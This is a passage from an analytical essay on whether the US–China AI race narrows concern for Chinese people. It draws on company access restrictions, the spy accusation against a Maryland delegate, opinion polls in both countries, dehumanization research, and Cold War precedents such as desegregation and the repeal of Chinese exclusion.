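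The Anthropic rule restricts companies based on their ownership rather than their employees' nationality. A Chinese citizen at a German company in Munich can use the models at work, but a Singaporean at a Chinese-owned company in Singapore cannot. People living in China lose access whatever they think of their government. A student in Chengdu who wants help with chemistry homework poses no danger, though Anthropic would have trouble distinguishing her from someone working for a rival laboratory.

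In the same announcement, Anthropic included China among "adversarial nations". Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher at the company, left that month for Google DeepMind. He wrote on his blog that his disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China made up about 40% of his reasons for leaving, and that most of the rest involved internal matters he could not discuss. He also believed that most of his colleagues disagreed with describing China as adversarial.

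Yao's departure, which no rule required, shows that a company can lose someone because of how it describes his country, even when its policy does not apply to him. His is only one account, so it can't show how common his reaction was. Anthropic could have made the same security argument about the Chinese government, and the phrase "adversarial government" might have troubled him less.

The companies have real secrets to protect. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI technology to benefit China. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI was trying to prevent theft by limiting which employees can see its most sensitive work and by using fingerprint scanners. Those measures apply to staff of any nationality, but the newspaper had also reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and others were vetting staff more strictly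 because of Chinese espionage. How that vetting treats applicants with family in China is not public.

### How China keeps its own people in

China's measures mostly restrict Chinese people. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who still went had to report their plans. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The officials had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request and held on bail for almost three years.

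The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and could not travel abroad freely. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Beijing has not published these restrictions on researchers, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the American visa statements. Nobody knows how many people they affect.

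Restrictions by employer cover fewer people than restrictions by nationality, but they can be harder on those people. An American visa officer can keep a Chinese engineer out of one country, while an employer that holds her passport can stop her from travelling abroad at all. Rules on both sides may also keep Chinese AI researchers away from conferences, whether they fear American border officers or their own government. American researchers then meet fewer of the people they hear described as rivals.

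In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would still let foreigners use Chinese AI through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, among other aims, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A company in Kenya that relies on a Chinese supplier could be harmed by these rules, but they do not restrict anyone on the basis of nationality.

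China has become more welcoming to foreign scientists. In October 2025 it created a visa for young science and technology graduates that doesn't require sponsorship by a Chinese employer. According to 凤凰网, the head of an American association of international educators told reporters that some students who might once have gone to the United States were choosing China. China's welcome, like Trump's reversal on students, may owe more to self-interest than to concern for foreigners.

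### A spying accusation over an AI bill

Chao Wu, a Democrat in Maryland's House of Delegates, was born in Hubei province and came to the United States in 2003 for a doctorate in engineering. In 2025 he proposed a bill requiring generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data, but it died in committee. On 30 April 2026 two Republican delegates, Mark Fisher and Brian Chisholm, posted a 13-minute video suggesting that Wu had proposed the bill to help China obtain trade secrets. They mocked his accent and found it "sketchy" that he used a Mac, The Banner reported. Chisholm said the Chinese government sends "spies, people like Chao Wu", according to Maryland Matters' *Md. lawmakers condemn ‘deeply offensive,’ ‘racist’ video targeting immigrant delegate*.

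People can reasonably worry that disclosure rules would expose trade secrets, but California passed a similar law in 2024, and the video mentioned none of the eight cosponsors of Wu's bill. The two delegates' one other argument was a Washington Examiner story, which said that Wu had been involved as a student, two decades earlier, with a campus group that the State Department later linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Belonging to a student club is weak evidence of spying, and Wu's accent isn't evidence of it. Fisher said in the video that being Asian "doesn't mean you're a Chinese Communist", but continued to imply that Wu worked for Beijing.

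The Democratic speaker asked for an apology, and Jason Buckel, who leads the chamber's Republicans, said he had no reason to believe that Wu was affiliated with the Chinese government. Fisher and Chisholm refused to apologize, The Banner reported. By October a group of Asian American politicians had raised more than $60,000 for Democratic candidates of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, according to *Lawmakers raising money to defeat Republicans who mocked China-born colleague* (Wood, 2026). The attack did not shut Wu out, since he kept his seat after the video and said he would keep working on new technologies. But a less established politician with a Chinese name might decide to leave AI bills to someone else.

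The wider US–China rivalry, and not only the AI contest, probably contributed to what happened to Wu. *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans* (Zhao, 2026) argues that racism against Chinese Americans has grown with that rivalry, especially since the trade war began in 2018. Fisher and Chisholm could have made the same accusation over a bill about farmland or ports. But Wu had held elected office since 2018, and he told Maryland Matters that this was the first time anyone had called him a Chinese spy.

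## Have the American and Chinese publics grown more hostile?

Americans' opinion of China improved after 2023 as talk of an AI race spread, the opposite of what one would expect if that talk were making them more hostile. In the Pew Research Center's spring surveys of American adults, the share with a favourable opinion of China rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in March 2026 (Silver and Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). The share who called China an enemy of the United States, rather than a competitor or a partner, fell from 42% in 2024 to 28% in January 2026.

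| % of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to China, all | 14 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| Favourable, Republicans | 10 | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| Favourable, Democrats | 18 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
| Call China an enemy, all | 38 | 42 | 33 | 28 |
| Enemy, Republicans | 53 | 59 | 45 | 44 |
| Enemy, Democrats | 27 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

In 2026, 71% of Americans still had an unfavourable opinion of China. But the recovery in favourable opinion may be larger than it looks, because Pew has switched from telephone polls to an online panel, which gives lower figures. In spring 2020 it used both methods, and found 27% favourable by telephone and 19% online. If that eight-point gap still holds, the 27% favourable in 2026 corresponds to about 35% by telephone, close to the 38% of 2018. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which asks Americans to rate China from 0 to 100, also found a rebound.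 The average rating rose from 24 in August 2024, the lowest in almost fifty years of polling, to 35 a year later.

Opinion may have stopped improving since then. In May 2026, 54% of Americans told YouGov that China was unfriendly or an enemy. In late November the figure was 60%, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference could be due to chance.

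These questions are about China, and people may answer them with the government, the economy or the population in mind. The share of Americans with confidence in Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs also rose, from 8% in 2023 to 17% in 2026, so their warming doesn't seem limited to the Chinese people. The experiments on American prejudice suggest that fear of the Chinese state can lower people's regard for Chinese Americans, so it is mildly reassuring that fewer Americans now call China an enemy. But this decline doesn't show that Americans give Chinese people's interests more weight than before.

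### Why did Americans warm to China?

Younger Americans like China more than older ones do. In Pew's 2026 survey, 34% of adults under 50 had a favourable opinion, compared with 19% of those aged 50 or over. Age makes the most difference among Republicans, with 55% of those aged 50 or over calling China an enemy, compared with 32% of those under 50. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (2026) reports that 62% of Baby Boomers but only 34% of Generation Z see China's rise as a critical threat.

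Young people replacing old ones can't explain the national change, though. After three years, only about 5% of the adult population is new. Even if these new adults were 20 points more favourable to China than the people who had died, the national figure would have risen by about one point, but it rose by 13. Most of the change must have come from people who changed their minds.

One possible reason is that anger about the pandemic faded. Yeung, reporting for CNN, contrasts the new mood with the years when COVID-19 set off a wave of anti-Asian hate crimes. But the timing only partly supports this explanation. In Pew's telephone polls, the favourable share fell from 38% to 26% between 2018 and 2019, during the trade war and before the pandemic. In the online polls, the share was lower in 2023 than in 2020 or 2021. The 2023 survey came weeks after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese surveillance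 balloon, which may have done more to lower opinion that year than memories of the virus. Fading anger could still have helped the recovery after 2023.

A second explanation, that Trump became friendlier to Beijing, fits the timing poorly. Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) notes that he had sought warmer relations with Xi since a trade truce in November 2025. If his tone were the main cause, Republicans' views should have changed most after the truce, but their largest shift came earlier. Between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, the share of Republicans calling China an enemy fell by 14 points. By the end of that period, Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods. Republicans may simply have felt safer with their own party in power. Between 2025 and 2026, almost all of the change was among Democrats, only 11% of whom trusted Trump to make good decisions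 about China. Some may have warmed to China because he had targeted it, along with many American allies.

Trump's tone may have influenced his own party more slowly. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, September 2026) reported that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, supported cooperation and engagement with China.

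Yeung also mentions a growing curiosity about Chinese culture and entertainment on social media. This would fit the age pattern in Silver and Clancy, who report that opinion improved especially among younger adults and Democrats. But people who already like China are more likely to watch Chinese videos, so it is hard to tell whether the curiosity or the better opinion came first.

Another possibility is that most people pay little attention to the AI race. In June 2026, a third of Americans told Pew they weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, while 36% said China was and 12% said the United States was. In Ralston's experiment, stories of American decline increased resentment of Asian Americans, so one might expect hostility to grow among people who believe their country is behind. Perhaps Americans who think China leads in AI don't see this as a sign of American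 decline.

This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from race talk, which could have slowed the recovery even as opinions of China improved. In the experiments, threat messages moved attitudes toward Asian Americans by about 0.2 standard deviations. If race talk had an effect of that size on opinions of China, the favourable share in 2026 would have been about 34% without it, instead of 27%.

But the trend weakens the case that growing anger in the country as a whole drove the exclusions of 2025 and 2026. Public opinion of China was improving when Rubio announced his student visa policy and when the 11 senators asked for a ban at the national laboratories. Rubio and the senators may have been responding to older Republicans, most of whom still call China an enemy, or acting without much regard to public opinion, as Wæver's early account of securitization would allow.

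### Do Americans want to win the race?

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of adults consider it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% consider it somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Older people and Republicans are the most likely to consider it extremely or very important. Among those aged 65 or over, 56% do, compared with 26% of those under 30.

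RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey from the spring of 2025 in which 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the US government, paid for the survey from its own income and donations. A 6 is just above the middle of the scale, so the 72% is best compared with the 77% in Pew's survey who called leadership at least somewhat important. The two results are therefore closer than they seem from RAND's headline, which suggests a much more competitive public. RAND also labelled the top of its scale "critical to U.S. national interest", which may have encouraged people to think about security.

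In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI thought American leadership in it mattered more, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, Americans' opinions of China may shape how they see the AI race more than the reverse.

In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. A majority chose the rules, even if this might mean giving up the lead to China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Change Research named no outside sponsor. In a poll it ran a year earlier, majorities supported both keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

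In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports on a March 2026 poll in which more people supported guardrails and copyright protection than believed America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, paid for the poll. The result agrees with the Change Research poll but warrants more caution, because the coalition campaigns for copyright protection and had an obvious interest in the result.

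These answers don't show concern for Chinese people, because someone can want safe AI only for her own children's sake. They do help show whether the public believes the race is a matter of survival. A voter who believed China would dominate her country if it lost the lead would be unlikely to give up that lead for better safety rules. But voters were told only that stricter rules might make America lose the lead, so some may have chosen the rules because they doubted America would lose it. None of these polls described what losing might involve, and a vivid description of defeat could change many answers.

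Americans are more guarded about sharing AI research with China than about sharing other kinds of research. In YouGov's May 2026 poll of 1,068 adults, 53% said that American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, and 10% said they should. For medical research, 39% favoured sharing and 31% opposed it. This difference suggests that Americans still give some weight to Chinese lives, although they may also favour sharing medical research because they expect to benefit from Chinese work in return.

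In 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether news articles could change what Americans thought about an AI arms race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results. All participants first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, according to leading analysts. Some then read one of three short news articles. In one, a national security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third contained the same warning and a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

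Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. The article that called for staying ahead of China made no detectable difference. Because the control group had also read about an arms race, the experiment tested what different arguments add once people have heard that there is a race, not whether race framing itself works. It also measured support for policies rather than attitudes toward Chinese people, and in 2018 few Americans had ever used a chatbot.

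### What do people in China think of the United States?

Chinese opinion of the United States is low, but it is not clear that it has fallen steadily. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an annual online survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that the average rating of the United States rose from 1.85 out of 5 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025, among 2,000 people surveyed in July and September. Opinion seems to have worsened later in the year. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) used another online panel for the Carter Center, an American peace organization, and Emory University. It reports that average feeling toward the United States fell from 37 out of 100 in the summer of 2025 to 34 at the end of the year, while the share who saw the country as a threat to China's national security rose from 61% to 73%. The summer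 survey was a smaller trial run, so the comparison is not exact.

Part of the explanation may be that Chinese opinion responds quickly to what the two governments do. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, were polling 1,002 people by telephone when the two governments announced a trade agreement on 12 May 2025. Before the announcement, 13% called the United States a friend of China; afterwards, 20% did. In the Tsinghua survey, people who had just read negative news about US–China relations rated the United States at 35 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who had read no news and 48 for those who had read positive news. Opinions that change this easily could become more hostile quickly in a crisis, but they could also recover.

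AI doesn't seem to be the main grievance. Only 8% of people in the Tsinghua survey picked technological competition as the most important influence on relations with the United States, while 52% picked economic and trade interests. About 79% thought the United States was trying to contain China's rise, and chip controls would probably do the most damage by reinforcing that belief. But in the Carter Center survey, 68% saw technological innovation as a shared interest of the two countries.

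These surveys mostly measure views of the United States as a country, and only a question about visas comes close to measuring views of Americans themselves. After hearing about American threats to the visas of Chinese students and workers, 40% of Chinese respondents wanted their government to restrict Americans in China in the same way, 32% wanted no change, and 28% wanted to encourage more Americans to come. The question presented restrictions as a response to American policy, so the result suggests that one country's exclusions can create support for exclusions in the other.

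People polled in China may not tell a stranger what they think about politics, as Kafura and colleagues acknowledge. Criticizing the United States is safe, so the surveys could exaggerate hostility toward it. But the pressure to conform has probably not changed much from year to year, so the trends may be more reliable than the levels.

### Chinese technologists and Anthropic

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2026) describes how some Chinese AI researchers have become furious with Anthropic. One might expect Chinese AI researchers to be the last people in China to turn against Americans, because they read American papers, meet Americans at conferences and sometimes work for American companies.

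On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely. He expected AI to match his own skill at writing low-level code for chips within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He wrote that this would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on his blog and on the sites Zhihu and Xiaohongshu mostly supported him. The descriptions of Anthropic that Irene Zhang quotes include "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

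The second phrase is dehumanizing if taken literally. But people use such insults about companies and their bosses without believing them, and the target was an American company, not Americans in general. Liu was complaining about who would control AI, and he wanted everyone to have cheap access to the best systems. That is not a narrow moral circle, although it also suits his employer, which sells open and cheap models.

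Online comments show that people can use this language in China's technology communities without much disapproval, but not how many people agree with it, because angry readers are more likely to comment and websites tend to promote popular replies. Censorship also skews which views appear. Liu cut short a passage on communism because he worried about censors, yet his attack on an American company stayed online, and a state-owned news outlet covered it sympathetically. Someone who wanted to defend Anthropic might reasonably have kept quiet. The comments are also weak evidence that hostility has grown, because nobody has compared them with a similar set from, say, 2022.

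Irene Zhang thinks Chinese technologists are angry because they used to believe that their American counterparts shared their ambitions and practical outlook, and are now discovering that some Americans really do see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese acquaintance that Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports export controls because he wants democracies to lead in a very powerful technology. The acquaintance found this too simple to believe. In Zhang's account, many people who doubt the stated reason conclude that the real one is hostility to China. Anthropic's critics in China may therefore be reacting to contempt that they wrongly infer, as well as to real restrictions on companies like theirs.

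### How Chinese media use American racism

Kim, whose message about the virus did not change Americans' attitudes, also ran an experiment in China. He reported it in *Anti-Asian Racism and the Racial Politics of U.S.-China Great Power Rivalry* (2022) and later published the study in Political Science Quarterly as *Anti-Asian Racism and the Rise of Hawkish Mass Opinion in China*. He first searched more than two million articles in two official newspapers, the People's Daily and the Global Times, and found that coverage of anti-Asian racism had jumped in 2020. The articles mainly either blamed the racism on American politicians who wanted public support for confronting China or used it to accuse the United States of hypocrisy about human rights.

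In March 2022, Kim recruited 2,007 Chinese adults online and randomly assigned each to read one of three texts. Two drew on real newspaper articles and opened with the same facts about a rise in anti-Asian hate crimes. One of these then argued that Washington was reviving the "Yellow Peril" to make the case for war with China, and the other made the charge of hypocrisy. The control group read about pandas moving into new enclosures.

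The Yellow Peril text increased support for hawkish foreign policies by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and support for using force in the South China Sea by about 3. It also widened the gap between how warmly people felt toward Asians and toward white people by about 4 points. The text on hypocrisy increased support for China's political system and the sense that China is a victim, but had no clear effect on foreign policy views.

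These are small effects from a single reading, and Chinese readers see such articles often. It is harder to tell which part of the text caused them, because the Yellow Peril text also described 800 American military bases overseas, half of them surrounding China, and 130,000 troops in the region. Reading about the bases could make someone more hawkish without any thought of racism. Kim accepts that his texts combined several messages. His sample was also better educated than the Chinese population, and he asked about white people, a category that includes most Europeans and leaves out many Americans.

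News about American racism affects opinion outside China too. *Anti-Asian Hate Crimes and American Reputation*, by Yang and colleagues, reports an experiment in nine Asian countries in which reading about hate crimes in the United States increased unfavourable views of the country by about 10 percentage points. The American exclusions of 2025 and 2026 give Chinese newspapers more material of this kind. Some of it needs no exaggeration to portray Americans as racist, such as the two Maryland delegates calling Chao Wu a spy.

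### Could dehumanization become mutual?

Kim's participants were reading about how Americans treat people who look like them. More than half of his sample agreed that humiliation still describes how foreigners treat China. Psychologists use the term meta-dehumanization for a stronger belief, that another group sees one's own as less than human. This belief could spread hostility in both directions. Suppose an American official describes Chinese engineers as a disciplined swarm, and people in China conclude that Americans think of them as insects. Some reply that Americans are barely human, American newspapers report the reply, and their readers feel despised in turn. Each side believes it is only answering the other, and the process can begin even with a careless remark that few Americans agree with.

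In *The enemy as animal*, Bruneau and Kteily (2017) measured mutual dehumanization by surveying 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians in the West Bank in August 2014, during a war in Gaza that killed more than 2,000 Palestinians and about 70 Israelis. They used the Ascent of Man scale, which runs from an ape-like ancestor (0) to a fully evolved human (100). On average, Israelis rated Palestinians 40 points lower than Israelis, and Palestinians rated Israelis 37 points lower than Palestinians. Each group placed the other closer to the ape-like ancestor than to the modern human.

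On both sides, people who dehumanized the other side more were angrier and less willing to negotiate, even after Bruneau and Kteily controlled for their politics. The researchers also asked the Israelis how many Palestinian civilians it would be acceptable to kill to save one wounded Israeli soldier. Half chose 1,000, the highest number allowed. Some of them might have stopped short of a higher limit, but their answers come much closer to moral exclusion than anything in the polls on China.

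These surveys show that two sides in a conflict can dehumanize each other almost equally, even when one has far less power. They don't show that one side's dehumanization caused the other's. Both groups were living through a war, and fear or grief could have produced similar ratings even if neither side had known what the other thought of it. Bruneau and Kteily also surveyed each group only once, so dislike of negotiations might have come before dehumanization.

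Americans and Chinese people are far less hostile to each other than Israelis and Palestinians are. In the earlier American sample, ratings of Americans and Chinese people differed by 3 points, less than a tenth of the gap between Israelis' ratings of the two groups, or between Palestinians'. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, and few people in either country have lost a relative to the other.

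Researchers could check whether the process has begun by asking people in both countries to rate how evolved they consider the other population and to guess, on the same scale, how that population would rate them. If Chinese participants guessed that Americans would rate them at 50, when Americans rated them close to 90, the mistaken guess would itself be a danger, and correcting it might reduce that danger.

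## Has rivalry ever widened concern for outsiders?

A government that wants other countries' support has to worry about what their people think of it, and that can help a group it would otherwise neglect. The best evidence comes from the Cold War. The United States was asking newly independent countries in Asia and Africa to side with it against the Soviet Union while many American states still segregated Black and white schoolchildren. Although Black Americans were not foreigners, much of white society acted as if it did not owe them fair treatment.

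### Segregation in the eyes of the world

The legal historian Mary Dudziak argued in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) that foreign criticism helped push the US government toward civil rights. In State Department files, she found diplomats' reports of bad press from all over the world. In 1946 a newspaper in Fiji described the lynching of four Black people in Georgia. A columnist in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) called the colour bar in Washington "the greatest propaganda gift any country could give the Kremlin", and the Soviet Union did use it in propaganda. A Shanghai editorial argued in 1948 that the atomic bomb and the dollar were enough to dominate the world, but that leading it also required moral superiority. Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, wrote in 1946 that his department often found it "next to impossible to formulate a satisfactory answer to our critics".

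In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black families who challenged segregated schools in Brown v. Board of Education. According to *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak, 2004), the department's lawyers gave only one reason for the government's interest in the case, which was that segregation harmed foreign relations. They wrote that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Every daily newspaper in India put the decision on its front page, and American officials planned to show audiences in 90 countries a film of Black and white children going to school together in Baltimore.

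It is harder to know how much foreign opinion influenced the judges. Dudziak found little about it in the Court's case files and relied on the justices' letters, speeches and travels. When Justice William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he faced was why America tolerated lynching. She calls foreign policy one critical factor among others. Black organizations had been fighting segregation in court for years, and an adviser had told President Truman that he needed Black votes in the 1948 election. The law professor Derrick Bell argued that white Americans accommodate Black Americans' interest in equality only when doing so also serves their own interests. If he was right, the Cold War gave white officials a reason to grant what Black Americans had long demanded.

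The reforms also did little beyond what foreigners could see. In 1955 the Supreme Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which let them delay. Two years later President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a white high school, and the foreign press praised him. Arkansas then passed a complicated law on school transfers that let officials keep much of the segregation. When the Court upheld laws of this kind, newspapers that had followed the Little Rock crisis in detail did not report it.

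The government also punished Black Americans who criticized it too harshly abroad. In 1951 William Patterson of the Civil Rights Congress, a left-wing group, submitted a petition to the United Nations that accused the United States of genocide. The State Department asked him to surrender his passport, and officials seized it when he came home. The department also sponsored foreign trips by speakers with a more flattering message. One speaker, Max Yergan, told a Lagos audience in 1952 that American race relations were improving and that communism was a "sinister force". Dudziak concludes that the Cold War both harmed the civil rights movement and created an opportunity for limited reform.

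Segregationists also used the Cold War to defend their position. As Briker and Driver show in *Brown and Red*, they called integration a communist idea and warned that racial equality would cause the discord Moscow wanted. Many of them sincerely believed this, and the argument helped turn the defence of segregation from a southern cause into a national one. Both sides could therefore claim to be helping defeat the Soviet Union, and the rivalry did not guarantee that the integrationists' argument would prevail.

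Chinese newspapers now report American racism much as Soviet ones did, and news of anti-Asian hate crimes also worsens opinions of the United States elsewhere in Asia, so racism at home can still damage America's reputation abroad. That risk could help Chinese Americans only if a senior official argued again, as Dean Acheson did, that discrimination at home harms foreign relations, and persuaded colleagues to act on it.

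### A quota of 105 for an ally

Rivalry can also raise the standing of people whose country is an ally. American law had kept out most Chinese immigrants since 1882. After Pearl Harbor, China was an ally, and Japan kept reminding the Chinese in its propaganda how the United States treated them. In his October 1943 *Message from President of United States Favoring Repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Law*, Roosevelt asked Congress to "correct a historic mistake and silence the distorted Japanese propaganda". Congress repealed the exclusion laws that December. According to Immigration History, Chinese immigrants became the first Asians who could naturalize.

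The Office of the Historian's *Repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Act, 1943* puts the new quota for Chinese immigrants at only around 105 a year and attributes the repeal almost entirely to the needs of the war. Roosevelt had assured Congress that so few immigrants could not threaten anyone's job. He also said that the law would put Chinese immigrants on a par with others, which was not true. Europeans counted against the quota of their country of citizenship, but a Chinese person from anywhere counted against the Chinese quota, even if she had never been to China. Congress did this partly because thousands of people from Hong Kong could otherwise have come each year under Britain's large and mostly unused quota.

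When Roosevelt signed the repeal of Chinese exclusion, his administration was still imprisoning Japanese Americans in camps. He told Congress that the Chinese deserved a "preferred status over certain other oriental people" because of what they had contributed to the war. Goodwill toward an ally also did not make every member of Congress more tolerant toward other groups. In the House debate on repeal, a Missouri congressman said that European countries must have had "compelling reasons" for driving out the Jews (JTA, *Congressman Attacks Jews During Debate in House on Chinese Immigration*, 1943).

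Some people supported repeal for reasons other than the war. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center displays a letter to Congress from W. Arthur Faus, who wanted to end all Asian exclusion because it was "unjust and insulting". People like him had failed to end exclusion before 1941. The alliance brought them the support of a president and a majority in Congress.

Congress repealed Chinese exclusion to flatter an ally, but it did not bring exclusion back after American and Chinese soldiers began fighting each other in Korea in 1950. The repeal also became a precedent for people with no part in the alliance. Congress opened immigration to Filipinos and Indians in 1946, gave all Asian countries small racial quotas in 1952, and abolished the quota system in 1965.

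### Does fear of China bring Americans together?

*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) found little support for the idea that a foreign threat also makes people kinder to fellow citizens they dislike. It tested the idea about Democrats and Republicans in three ways. In 2019 a New York Times columnist had predicted that Americans would come together once they realized how dangerous China was.

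She first measured how much the parties differed by how often software could guess a speaker's party from the wording of speeches in Congress. Speeches about a hostile country used to be less partisan during a crisis with that country, but the pattern depended on a handful of crises before 1940 and has since disappeared. She then compared Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president in 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012. The gap between the parties narrowed by about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and the rest could have been due to chance.

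Her third test was an experiment on 2,500 American adults in June 2019. Four-fifths of them read a summary of real intelligence findings about the threat from China, which Myrick attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. The rest read nothing. Compared with that group, Democrats and Republicans disagreed a third as much about whether China was a threat if they thought the summary came from experts, and twice as much if they thought it came from the Trump administration. The summary also increased support for using military force against China.

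Reading the report barely reduced people's preference for their own party. Those who had not read it rated their own party 53 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale. Among those who had, the gap was only one to three points smaller, even when the text described an "ideological battle" over democracy and human rights, and that difference could be chance.

Democrats and Republicans have since moved closer together on China. When researchers repeated much of the experiment in September 2023, a warning from either Biden or Trump made supporters of both parties favour tougher policies but did not change how much they disliked each other. Experiments in *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) did reduce polarization by combining a vivid foreign danger with agreement between the parties' leaders, but the same combination made people more willing to break the norms on using force against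 China. On this evidence, any unity Americans gain from the contest could come with harm to Chinese people.

### Aid during the Cold War

Countries outside a rivalry may benefit from it because both sides want their support. In *Foreign Aid*, Boschini and Olofsgård (2005) found that Western governments gave more aid when they felt more threatened by the Soviet bloc. They studied 17 donors from 1970 to 1997 and measured the threat by the military spending of the Soviet Union and its allies. Aid rose and fell with that spending in the 1970s and 1980s, but the link disappeared in the 1990s, when total aid dropped substantially.

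On average, the 17 donors gave less aid when Soviet-bloc military spending fell. This is evidence of strategic motives, because a generous donor should have given more, using some of the money it saved on its own armed forces. Aid from Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, however, did not seem to follow the threat. All 17 donors also faced the same level of Soviet-bloc spending in any one year, so something else that changed at the same time could have produced the pattern. Boschini and Olofsgård checked for budget problems and for new aid to Eastern Europe, and neither explained it.

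American economic aid during the Cold War did not go mainly to the poorest people. Lee (2022), in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War*, studied aid from 1955 to 1970 and used 466 diplomatic documents to help work out which side each country was on. The United States gave aid to 123 countries. Most of the 49 that got none were tiny or communist, so a poor family under a communist government generally received nothing. Neutral countries such as India and Egypt got more of their aid without conditions, because Washington wanted to influence their foreign policy. Allies got more aid designed to develop their economies, because a richer ally could better resist communism.

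Whether the aid worked seems to have depended on what the donor needed from the recipient. Bearce and Tirone (2010), in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments*, found that Western aid promoted economic growth only after 1990. They argue that donors could not credibly threaten to cut off a government they needed against the Soviet Union. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), stole on a huge scale while Washington valued him as an anti-communist, and lost most of his American aid only as the Cold War ended.

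That account is incomplete because, as Lee points out, such studies usually start in the 1970s, after the United States had ended many of its aid programmes for allies because they had succeeded. Bearce and Tirone's data begin in 1975. In *Buying Influence* (2010), Stone looked at aid from 1990 to 2001 and found the largest gains in growth where donors had security motives and the recipient had capable institutions. A selfish donor can therefore do a lot of good if its own safety depends on the recipient becoming richer, but it has less reason to care where the money goes if it only needs a vote or an airbase.

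Rivalry also gave recipients some bargaining power, because a government that disliked one donor's conditions could turn to the other side, according to Devpolicy's review of the research, *All (geo)politics is local* (2024). In 1986 the United States tried to tie its aid to how countries voted at the United Nations. Devpolicy reports that researchers found no link between aid and votes over the next three years, and that some recipients voted with Washington less often than before. But a government's freedom to ignore a donor helps its people only if the donor was asking for something bad for them. Mobutu, for example, had plenty of this freedom as ruler of Zaire, but it did little for the people there.

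### Proxy wars

The rivalry that led the superpowers to give more aid also led them to supply weapons. When Portugal left Angola in 1975, the Soviet Union and Cuba backed one armed movement, and the United States and South Africa backed another. The war killed around half a million people before it ended in 2002. Angolans had their own reasons to fight, and they kept fighting for a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, but foreign arms and troops made the war far bigger. The Cold War conflicts in Korea and Vietnam killed millions.

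Any account of how the rivalry affected outsiders should include these deaths. South Koreans suffered one of the worst of these wars, then received American aid that helped to rebuild their country. Angolans also suffered a war but received little comparable aid. Both superpowers had decided that these countries mattered, but a government can value a country as a place to fight its rival without giving much weight to the people who live there.

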